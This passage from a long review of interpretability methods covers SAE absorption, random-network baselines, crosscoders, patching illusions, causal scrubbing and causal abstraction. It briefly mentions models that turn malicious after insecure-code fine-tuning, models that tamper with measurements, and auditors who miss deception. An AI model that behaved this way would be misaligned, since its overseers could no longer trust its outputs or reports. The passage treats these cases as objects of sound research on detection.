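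"A is for Absorption" also trained SAEs on artificial features. Absorption appeared when one feature was active only alongside another, and disappeared when the features were independent. Every language-model SAE the paper tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in SAEs that had larger dictionaries or allowed fewer entries to be active at once.

Absorption can also lead an auditor to wrongly clear a model. An auditor who relies on a single feature to detect deception could miss cases that a more specific feature has absorbed. A linear probe can help find these cases. In this study, no SAE identified first letters as well as the linear probes did.

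### Dictionaries of different sizes

The same penalty makes an SAE's concepts depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six entries can learn one for each colour and each shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine entries can learn one for each combination, and needs only one. A researcher who saw only the larger SAE might conclude that the network has a separate concept for blue squares.

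Leask and colleagues added entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones to test whether each entry held new information or a new combination of information the smaller SAE already had. A better reconstruction means the smaller SAE was missing something, while a worse one means it already contained the information, which the combined SAE now includes twice. They found both kinds of entry in GPT-2 SAEs with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries.

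Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions that the first had learned. It split a feature for "Einstein" into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of basic units, and recommend trying several SAE sizes for each task. Features can also vary for reasons other than size. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs that behave similarly do not necessarily have reproducible features.

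### Shapes an SAE can find

An SAE's type also limits which concepts it can isolate. In two common types, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. Suppose three concepts sit at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A single threshold can isolate the concept at position 1 or 3, but not the one at position 2.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial clusters of two-dimensional points. Both of these SAE types perfectly isolated a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest. On a cluster that no line could separate, their F1 scores, which penalize both missed points and wrongly included ones, never exceeded 0.5. SpaDE, a new SAE type that measures distances to learned points, scored 1.0 on both clusters.

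A third common type, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of entries active for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on concepts that filled between 6 and 126 dimensions. It explained 80% of a concept's variance only when it had more active entries than the concept had dimensions. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, so it could also fail on concepts that differ in other ways. SAEs of the same type share an assumption, so their agreement is weak evidence about the shape of a concept.

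According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a method can represent a curved concept by learning either a group of directions whose combinations contain the curve or points along the curve. In both cases, no single entry represents the whole curve, so someone who reads the entries one by one could miss it. This is why Engels and colleagues grouped similar entries to find the weekday circle.

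### SAEs on random networks

Researchers often score an SAE with the detection test from the previous section, which checks whether a feature's description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test on SAEs for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models.

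A random network has learned nothing, but it still responds similarly each time the same word appears. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and the description "active on this word" is easy to verify. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance.

The networks did differ in the range of tokens their features responded to. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range, whereas most features in random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, as well as how well its description works. The 95% score for Qwen's neurons on the detection test doesn't measure abstractness.

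In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, chiefly the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

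They then trained restricted SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random initial values. In a looser version, each direction could turn, but its cosine with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. The looser version explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for a fully trained SAE, and its features were almost as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90).

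The looser SAE is less random than it sounds and could still learn a lot. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction.

The version with completely fixed directions is a better baseline, and it did clearly worse on some tests. It explained only 58% of the variance, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing one fact about something without disturbing others, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAE. But it matched the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70 when a single entry had to detect a concept such as the topic of a news story. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of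 the tests, not of SAEs in general.

### Features that seem unique to one model

Researchers can use a *crosscoder* to study what chat training adds to a model. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry has one direction for the original model and another for the chat model. If the original model's direction has length zero, the entry looks like a concept that chat training created.

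Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most such entries in a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were not specific to the chat model. Two features of the training loss explain this. The loss penalises the length of each direction, which can shrink a weak one to zero. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activations, and the crosscoder represents it with an amount a. With a penalty weight of 2, the loss is

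(c − a)² + 2a.

This is lowest at a = c − 1, or at zero if c is less than 1. If the concept contributes 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the original, the crosscoder represents these as 1 and 0. The concept therefore seems to be missing from the original model, although it is 40% as strong there as in the chat model.

The loss can also split a concept that both models share, because the loss is the same whether the concept is represented by one shared entry or by two entries, one for each model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

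They exposed both errors with a test called *latent scaling*. The test takes an entry's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple β that best fits the original model's activations. It repeats this for the chat model's activations and divides the first β by the second. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept that is new in the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally strong in both. In the example, the ratio is 0.8/2 = 0.4.

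To find out which error occurred, Minder and colleagues applied the test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, while splitting leaves it in the rebuilt part.

A crosscoder that dropped the penalty on lengths and kept only the most active entries in each batch of text showed few signs of either error. Its chat-only entries included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

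### A patch that creates its own effect

Interventions can mislead too. Patches in the entity binding experiments failed in informative ways, but a patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen in two dimensions.

Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and later layers read only the second coordinate. The component has no influence on the difference between the model's answers, because the second coordinate is 0 on both prompts. Now a researcher searches for a direction in which patching changes the answer, and finds v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations' projections on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. Patching from A into B along v therefore gives

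(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the answer can change. The prompts differ in the first coordinate and the second affects the answer, but the model itself never connects the two. So v only appears to store the concept that distinguishes the prompts.

Patching the whole activation reveals the problem because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged. A researcher should be suspicious when patching one direction has an effect but patching the entire component has none.

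Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a language model completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". One direction in a layer of neurons seemed to store the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little. Neuron layers are especially prone to this problem because many directions in them don't affect the layer's output. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, so they don't reject this kind of patching altogether.

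In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

The two-dimensional example shows why the definition is open to dispute. The same activations can be described using v and a perpendicular direction u = (1, −1)/√2. Both directions then distinguish the prompts and affect the answer, but their effects cancel. In this description, v does carry the concept, and patching it alone breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but think it implausible that so many layers contain variables that cancel exactly. Patching the whole component can show that it has no net effect on the difference between the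 answers, but not whether it contains variables that cancel.

### Testing against chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running so many tests. Méloux and colleagues take their title from this study and turn the random-network baseline into a statistical test. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

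p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

They applied this to probes that detect whether a film review is positive or negative. The probes did better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The test measures only what training added, so BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment. A word such as "awful" suggests that a review is negative, and even a random network can preserve enough of the word for a probe to use.

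When researchers compare a trained network with a random one, it matters which parts are random. To test a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places, Méloux and colleagues kept a small Pythia model's trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The probe explained about 45% of the variance from the word vectors alone and about 38% after the random layers. It did better with the trained layers, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the model. If they had randomised the word vectors too, they would have credited the trained layers with information that the word vectors already contained.

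Baselines also can't show which explanation is right when several fit the real network equally well. Suppose two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off B leaves the output correct, so A seems to explain everything. Switching off A instead gives the same evidence for B. To show that both matter, a researcher has to set A to 1 when the input is 0, and then do the same with B. Each change turns the output to 1, which wouldn't happen if only the other component mattered. When no available experiment can distinguish the explanations, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them.

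### Matching the baseline to the error

A baseline is useful only if it keeps the suspected source of error while removing the structure that the researcher claims to have found. A random network, for example, can't reveal that a feature has gaps. Some of the errors in this section need a different kind of comparison:

| Possible error | Comparison that can expose it |
|---|---|
| A probe memorises words or detects positions | Train the same probe on random labels that keep the shortcut |
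| A probe reads something the model doesn't use | Delete the probe's directions, then the same number of random ones |
| An SAE feature has absorbed another | Use a linear probe to find inputs the general feature misses, then switch off the features active there |
| A concept depends on dictionary size | Add entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one |
| An SAE can't isolate a concept's shape | Use a type of SAE with different assumptions |
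| Features reflect the text, not what the model learned | Train an SAE on the same model with random weights |
| A large dictionary matches concepts by chance | Train an SAE whose directions stay random |
| A shared concept looks new after chat training | Fit the feature's direction to both models' activations |
| A patch activates an unused pathway | Patch the whole component |

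## Scoring a set of concepts without knowing the right one

Baselines can expose artefacts, but a result can beat every baseline and still rest on the wrong concepts. Researchers would like a score that drops when a concept set is wrong, even if nobody has thought of a better set. Accuracy proofs provide such a score for small networks, since a weak guarantee can show that an explanation leaves something out. Other methods also work on networks too large for these proofs.

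### Swaps that should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a hypothesis about a network into a set of activation swaps that should not affect its performance. Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C plays no part. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation could come from any input.

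The method makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

1. Pick an input from the dataset and keep its correct answer.
2. Start at the output and list the components that feed into it.
3. For each component that matters under the hypothesis, pick a random input that gives the hypothesised variable the same value. For the others, pick any input.
4. Repeat this for the components that feed into those, back to the start of the network.
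5. Run the network on this mixture and measure its loss.

The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_original).

L_original is the loss of the unchanged network, and L_baseline is the loss when the behaviour under study has been destroyed. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the average loss. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100%.

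*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads. *Induction heads* are attention heads that continue repeated text. The model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears a second time, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs" and makes "ley" more likely. On text where this often helps, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The score measures how much of this 0.053 difference a hypothesis recovers.

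An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with *keys* from earlier tokens, then copies *values* from the tokens that match. In the standard account of induction, the query contains only the current token ("urs"). The key contains the token before each earlier one, which a head in the first layer supplies. The value contains only the token that the head copies ("ley"). The researchers scrubbed each of these inputs separately and then all three together:

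| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as if they read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

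The standard account left the loss at about 0.194, much closer to the baseline than to the original. The separate scores showed that the query was the weakest part, but not what it was missing. To find that out, the researchers looked at attention patterns and noticed that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. AI agents, which already write and test descriptions of single neurons, could take over some of this work.

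The last hypothesis scored lower than the previous one, but the researchers preferred it because it makes a definite claim about three heads that the other left unexplained. A hypothesis that allows no swaps always recovers 100%, even though it explains nothing, so scores are comparable only between hypotheses of about equal specificity.

The baseline also affects how good a score looks. Redwood Research's explanation of a network that checks whether parentheses are balanced recovered 72% against a baseline with shuffled answers. Shuffling gives a confident network a very high loss, so this baseline is easy to beat. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, whereas always giving a 26% probability of "balanced", the true share in the data, would have produced a loss of only 0.573.

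One of the method's authors later commented that they were confused about whether such scores mean an explanation is mostly right or basically wrong. Co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote in another comment that these negative results persuaded the team to give up interpretability research a few months later.

### High scores for false hypotheses

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings the researchers already knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers scored 24 hypotheses about that order, and those that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had a higher loss.

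Another program shows how a false hypothesis can pass. It adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its average error is therefore 2. A researcher who believes that the program ignores the last number may replace that number with the one from any other list:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
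| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. But half of the errors on individual inputs changed, which reveals the mistake. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly, because swaps then have more room to improve some answers. An automated search for high scores could also select hypotheses that benefit from it.

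Causal scrubbing also can't separate two variables that always agree in the data, because they allow exactly the same swaps.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave performance unchanged, whereas an *interchange intervention* makes a swap that should change the answer in a predictable way, as the patches in the entity binding experiments did. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind such tests, which treats an algorithm as a simplified version of a network.

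Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first storing V = a + b. To test this, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and copies the activations thought to store V from the second run into the first. V is 9 for the second input, so if the researcher is right, the first run should now output 9 + 3 = 12. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the network's output after this swap matches the output of the hypothesized algorithm after the same swap.

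The variable need not occupy particular neurons. Researchers can use an invertible function φ, called an *alignment map*, to convert the activations h into two parts:

φ(h) = (v, u),

where v is supposed to hold the variable and u holds everything else. If the second input gives (v′, u′), the new activation is φ⁻¹(v′, u). Most researchers allow only linear maps.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations, and that for every possible answer, some activation makes the later layers produce it. A flexible map can then recognise the input, calculate V itself and place the result in v, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In the other direction,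 the map can look up an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The accuracy still reached 100% on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The researchers also found near-perfect maps for small trained models that couldn't complete these sentences correctly.

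With a linear map, low accuracy shows that the variable is not stored linearly at this location. The algorithm could be wrong, or the network could store the variable elsewhere or nonlinearly. If the map is unrestricted, even high accuracy shows almost nothing. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

They found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed, which suggests a partial remedy. Researchers could report how complex a map they needed and how well equally complex maps perform on an untrained copy of the model. Even then, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns, researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is present.

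### Contradictions between known concepts

The concept frustration score of Parisini and colleagues requires only a task and some known concepts, whereas interchange interventions require an algorithm to test. The researchers look for unlabelled directions whose relations to the known concepts are unexpected, given how those concepts relate to each other.

They train three models on the same activations:

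- **A concept bottleneck model** predicts the known concepts with weighted sums, then predicts the task from those concepts alone. The weights for each concept give it a direction.
- **A sparse autoencoder** supplies unlabelled directions.
- **A small network** predicts the task directly from the activations. At each input, its gradient g is the direction that changes the prediction fastest.

They then compare directions with a version of the cosine that emphasises the parts that affect the task. If p is the small network's predicted probability, the similarity of two directions x and y is

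s(x, y) = xᵀFy / √(xᵀFx · yᵀFy), where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

The average covers only inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where the prediction is uncertain. Two known concepts q₁ and q₂ and an unlabelled direction d are *frustrated* if

sign s(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign [s(q₁, d) · s(q₂, d)].

One of the tasks was to detect sarcastic headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was intensity. Headlines with more positive sentiment tend to have less negative sentiment, but intense headlines tend to have more of both:

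| Pair | Sign |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentiment | − |
| Positive sentiment and intensity | + |
| Negative sentiment and intensity | + |

The first sign is negative but the product of the last two is positive, so the three are frustrated. Someone who knows only the two sentiments expects one to fall when the other rises, but intensity explains how both can rise together.

The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest value of |s(q₁, d) · s(q₂, d)| among the directions that fail the sign test. Suppose three directions lie in a plane, with positive sentiment at 0°, intensity at 60° and negative sentiment at 120°. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.5 between the two sentiments and 0.5 between intensity and each sentiment, so the score is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

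This example also shows why a score above zero is weak evidence of a missing concept. Three such directions can exist, since any direction halfway between two that are more than 90° apart produces the same signs. A dictionary with hundreds of entries could easily contain three such directions by chance.

A simulation by Parisini and colleagues supports this concern. The known concepts were the distances to the North and South Poles, measured along the surface at a given depth, and the missing concept was depth. On a round Earth, going deeper shortens both distances, while on a flat Earth it changes neither. The average score was 0.198 for the round Earth and 0.126 for the flat one, even though the missing concept should have caused no frustration on the flat Earth.

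They also simulated 600 datasets with 50 concepts each, of which the bottleneck model knew between 10 and 40:

| Missing concepts | Frustration score | Accuracy with known concepts only | Accuracy of the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the known ones | 0.016 | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Related and consistent | 0.028 | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Related and contradictory | 0.037 | 69.9% | 93.6% |

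The score was highest for contradictory concepts, as intended. But consistent concepts also raised it, so a high score may only mean that the missing concepts are related to the known ones.

The scores may have been this low because the simulated task depended on a weighted sum of the concepts. If the small network were exactly linear, g would point the same way for every input. Every similarity would then be +1 or −1, and the product of the three would always be +1, so the test could not detect frustration, whatever concepts were missing.

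Parisini and colleagues used 28,000 headlines and 887 photographs of gulls and terns for the real tasks. In the bird task, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. They compared the score for the two known concepts before and after adding the missing one to the bottleneck model.

| Task | Score with two concepts | Score with three | p-value |
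|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0488 |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.0488 |

The p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05. They match because the test ranks only ten differences, so few values are possible. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but they come from ten splits of the same data, and any two training sets share most of their examples. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest. The bottleneck model's accuracy also rose in both tasks, but the increases were not statistically significant.

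In both tasks, Parisini and colleagues already knew the missing concept and had chosen it because it formed a frustrated triple. The results therefore show that adding such a concept can lower the score, but not that a researcher could have used the score to discover it. Adding an unrelated third concept would be a useful control to test whether any addition lowers the score. In a real search, a high score would point to two known concepts and one unlabelled direction, and the researcher would still have to work out what that direction means.

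### What a model learns from a few examples

Researchers can also test a concept set without examining the network's internals. A model's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when it has only a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses inductive bias to test whether a model relies on a proposed *world model*, which assigns each input to a state. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board.

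The test has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels.

Vafa and colleagues then calculate two scores:

- R-IB = the probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state
- D-IB = 1 − the probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states

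Both scores are necessary because a model that always predicts 0 has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the two scores indicate whether the proposed states are too coarse or too fine for the model. A low R-IB indicates that they are too coarse, because the model separates inputs that the researcher treats as equivalent. A low D-IB indicates that they are too fine, because the model treats different states alike.

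The Othello models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, not the whole board. Two boards with different discs but the same legal moves therefore tended to get the same label. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that such models use the board to predict moves, because they may not rely on the board when they learn something new.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Newton's law would be a compact way to do this, because the gravitational force between two bodies depends only on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

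F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict these forces from a small number of examples, but its predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to find the law implied by its predictions. The formulas made no physical sense and differed between samples of the data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb that work for predicting orbits.

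A bad score could also mean that the fine-tuning failed to use variables the model has. But the score has practical value, since models that scored better also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the world model.

The test couldn't have revealed that Othello-GPT stores discs as "mine" and "theirs". It checks only whether two inputs have the same state, which doesn't depend on how someone describes the board. A poor choice of labels therefore can't lower the score, but researchers also can't tell from a good score which description the network uses. They also have to come up with any alternative themselves, as Vafa and colleagues did with "legal next moves" before testing it.

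### Concepts planted in the data

Researchers can check whether a method is trustworthy by testing it on data where they know the answer. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). One sentence was "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land", which is active, past, negative and fantasy. They could also make two concepts occur together more often, such as science and positive sentiment.

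They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. Most SAE features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Giving classifiers more features improved them noticeably, up to about ten features. When the correlation between two concepts rose above 0.5, most methods separated them less well, including probes trained with the correct labels.

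By these measures, the features looked well separated. Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature that had the strongest estimated effect on each concept, and used probes on the last layer to measure what changed. Their *selectivity* score is

selectivity = |effect on the intended concept| / sum of |effects on the other concepts|.

The average was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings, and 0.62 in the other. A score of 0.3 means the side effects add up to about three times the intended effect. The sum covers several other concepts, so a single side effect can be smaller than the intended one. Some individual features were much more selective than the average.

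Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). This can happen even when neither feature is selective, as in this invented example:

| Steering with | Change in past tense | Change in negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Past tense" feature | +2 | +1 |
| "Negative sentiment" feature | +0.5 | +3 |
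| Both | +2.5 | +4 |

The two features don't interfere with each other, but each one changes both concepts. Researchers who found that two features respond to different concepts and combine by addition might wrongly conclude that they can control each concept separately.

In the main experiment, the researchers set each feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Steering this strongly could itself cause side effects, though they tried other strengths too. The sentences are also much more uniform than ordinary text.

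A more basic limit of planted concepts is that Mueller and colleagues know which concepts they put into the sentences, but not which variables the language model uses to process them. Their probes could read each concept without picking up the others, so the information is available separately in the activations, but the model may still link some of the concepts in its later layers. A bad steering score therefore shows that a feature doesn't control one concept alone, but the reason could be either that the SAE is flawed or that the model doesn't keep the concepts apart. Small programs like the one that adds four digits avoid this problem, because the researchers also know how the answer is computed.

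### Stating what an experiment can settle

All of these scores are compatible with more than one explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to say which explanations remain. They recommend specifying three things for each claim:

- the **estimand**, which is the exact quantity the researcher wants to know;
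- the **interventions** that would measure it;
- the **equivalence class**, which contains all the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the approach with refusals. The same activations can raise three different questions, and an answer to one does not settle the next:

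| Question | What a positive answer does not show |
|---|---|
| Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | That the model represents refusal there |
| Does changing them change how often it refuses? | That the effect holds for new kinds of jailbreak |
| Would changing them have made it refuse this particular prompt? | That the same change works on other prompts |

An equivalence class depends on which experiments are possible. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, in the Othello case, "black" and "mine" are equivalent when researchers edit one position at a time, but not when they push along one fixed direction on both players' turns. If Li and colleagues had listed the descriptions that fitted their edits, "mine" could have come up before anyone studied a neuron,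 though someone would still have had to think of it.

Researchers can also use identifiability results to predict what a method will recover. For example, *sparse shift autoencoders* learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Joshi and colleagues explain that these networks provably recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, if the method's assumptions hold. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them. Tests by Mueller and colleagues partly support this. Sparse shift autoencoders identified concepts about equally well until two concepts were perfectly correlated. But in Gemma, steering with their features was about as unselective as steering with other SAEs' features, so recovering a concept did not guarantee control over it.

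Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by its results. Shlegeris, for instance, doubts that faithful explanations of large models are feasible and would instead test whether a technique helps with a practical task, such as detecting when a model tampers with measurements. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task doesn't show when the technique will work elsewhere, and that causal assumptions can help predict this. Those assumptions are hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its true concepts. Joshi and colleagues accept this and ask only which differences the available experiments can reveal.

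## What the cases share, and an order of checks

In most of these cases, researchers found the mistake when one experiment distinguished between two sets of concepts that earlier experiments could not distinguish. They had not always planned that experiment.

| Case | Assumed | What gave the mistake away | Planned or by chance | What supports the replacement | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
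| Othello | Squares are black, white or empty | A neuron whose preferred colours swapped every other move | Chance, while looking for something simpler | A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" with 0.4% errors, and edits along its directions | Whether the model stores squares and their contents separately |
| Modular addition | Numbers lie on a line | A few sharp peaks in the spectrum | Exploration | Deleting frequencies | Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm |
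| Numbers in language models | A magnitude along one direction | Wrong answers with a single wrong digit | Planned | Flipping digit circles, and patching in a line with four circles | How much models use magnitude, and whether newer ones use circles |
| Truth | One direction separates true from false | Accuracy below 50% on negated sentences | Planned | A direction that works with and without "not" | Whether models have one truth variable or several |
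| Entity binding | List position alone | Patches that failed in the middle of long lists | Planned | A formula that adds the name and a pointer | Whether ordinary errors have the same causes |
| Rhyme | Claude picks the rhyme at the end of the line | "Rabbit" features active before the line began | Planned study, unexpected answer | Injecting another word at that point | Which other models plan |
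| Emergent misalignment | Insecure code teaches only insecure coding | Malicious answers to unrelated questions | Unexpected behaviour, then a planned search | Steering with the "toxic persona" feature in both directions | Whether the cause is a persona, a style or overlapping features |
| Chess | A list of human concepts covers AlphaZero's | Probe scores that stopped rising halfway through the network | By-product of planned probing | Four grandmasters who improved, without a control group | Whether the concepts are new or new combinations |
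| Cat-and-car neuron | Two unrelated concepts share a neuron | Neurons that became clearer as the tools improved | Chance | Images that raise or lower its activation | Whether "V shape" predicts its response to new images |

Only the mistakes about numbers, truth and binding were found with tests that researchers could have planned in advance to catch them. The table also leaves out mistakes nobody has noticed, so we can't tell from it how often planned tests succeed.

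### Hidden factors and uniform inputs

Several errors involved a second variable that changed what the assumed one meant. In Othello, the meaning reversed depending on whose turn it was, and for truth, negation reversed it. In entity binding, the place in the list affected how well the positional account worked but did not reverse anything.

A short calculation shows why such a factor is easy to miss. Suppose the activation along some direction is s·x, where x is the concept and s is a hidden factor equal to +1 or −1. If s is +1 in a share q of the training inputs, the average signal for a linear probe is

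q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

of its full strength. When both values are equally common, as in Othello, the signal is zero and the probe visibly fails. When s is +1 in 90% of the inputs, 80% of the signal remains. The probe then seems to work, and it gives reversed answers on the other 10%.

Uniform test inputs kept researchers from noticing that several of their concepts were wrong. The datasets for early truth probes contained few negated sentences, and early binding experiments used lists too short to have middle positions. The number probes had the opposite problem, since their inputs covered too wide a range.

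A hidden factor does not explain every case. For example, language models store numbers in a different shape than researchers assumed, and the list of chess concepts left out combinations.

In several cases, the first evidence also fitted more than one account. Edits to Othello boards worked whether the model stored colour or ownership, and finding the months arranged in a circle did not show that the model adds by moving around it. Choosing the simplest account would not have been reliable. The later account was simpler for Othello and, if Cammarata's team is right, for the cat-and-car neuron, but more complicated for truth, binding and numbers.

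### An order of checks

Before publishing a claim that a model represents a concept, a researcher could work through the following checks in order. Nobody has tested whether this order catches more mistakes than another, but each check produces something that a later one needs. For example, the search for patterns uses the errors from a transfer test.

| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
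| 1. Write down rival concept sets and the inputs on which their predictions differ | A few hours, no computing | A concept nobody has thought of |
| 2. Run baselines | One repeat of the analysis per baseline, or dozens for a p-value | A real variable with the wrong name |
| 3. Compare linear and nonlinear probes | One more probe per layer | Wrong labels, if the hidden factor never varies |
| 4. Test transfer across every condition that should not matter | New labelled data for each condition | A condition nobody varied, or a variable the model doesn't use |
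| 5. Inspect spectra and error patterns | Little, since the data already exist | Two algorithms with the same spectrum |
| 6. Intervene, and log outputs that no hypothesis predicts | Access to the activations, many runs, and time to read the outputs | Concepts that predict the same outputs, or a second copy of the variable |
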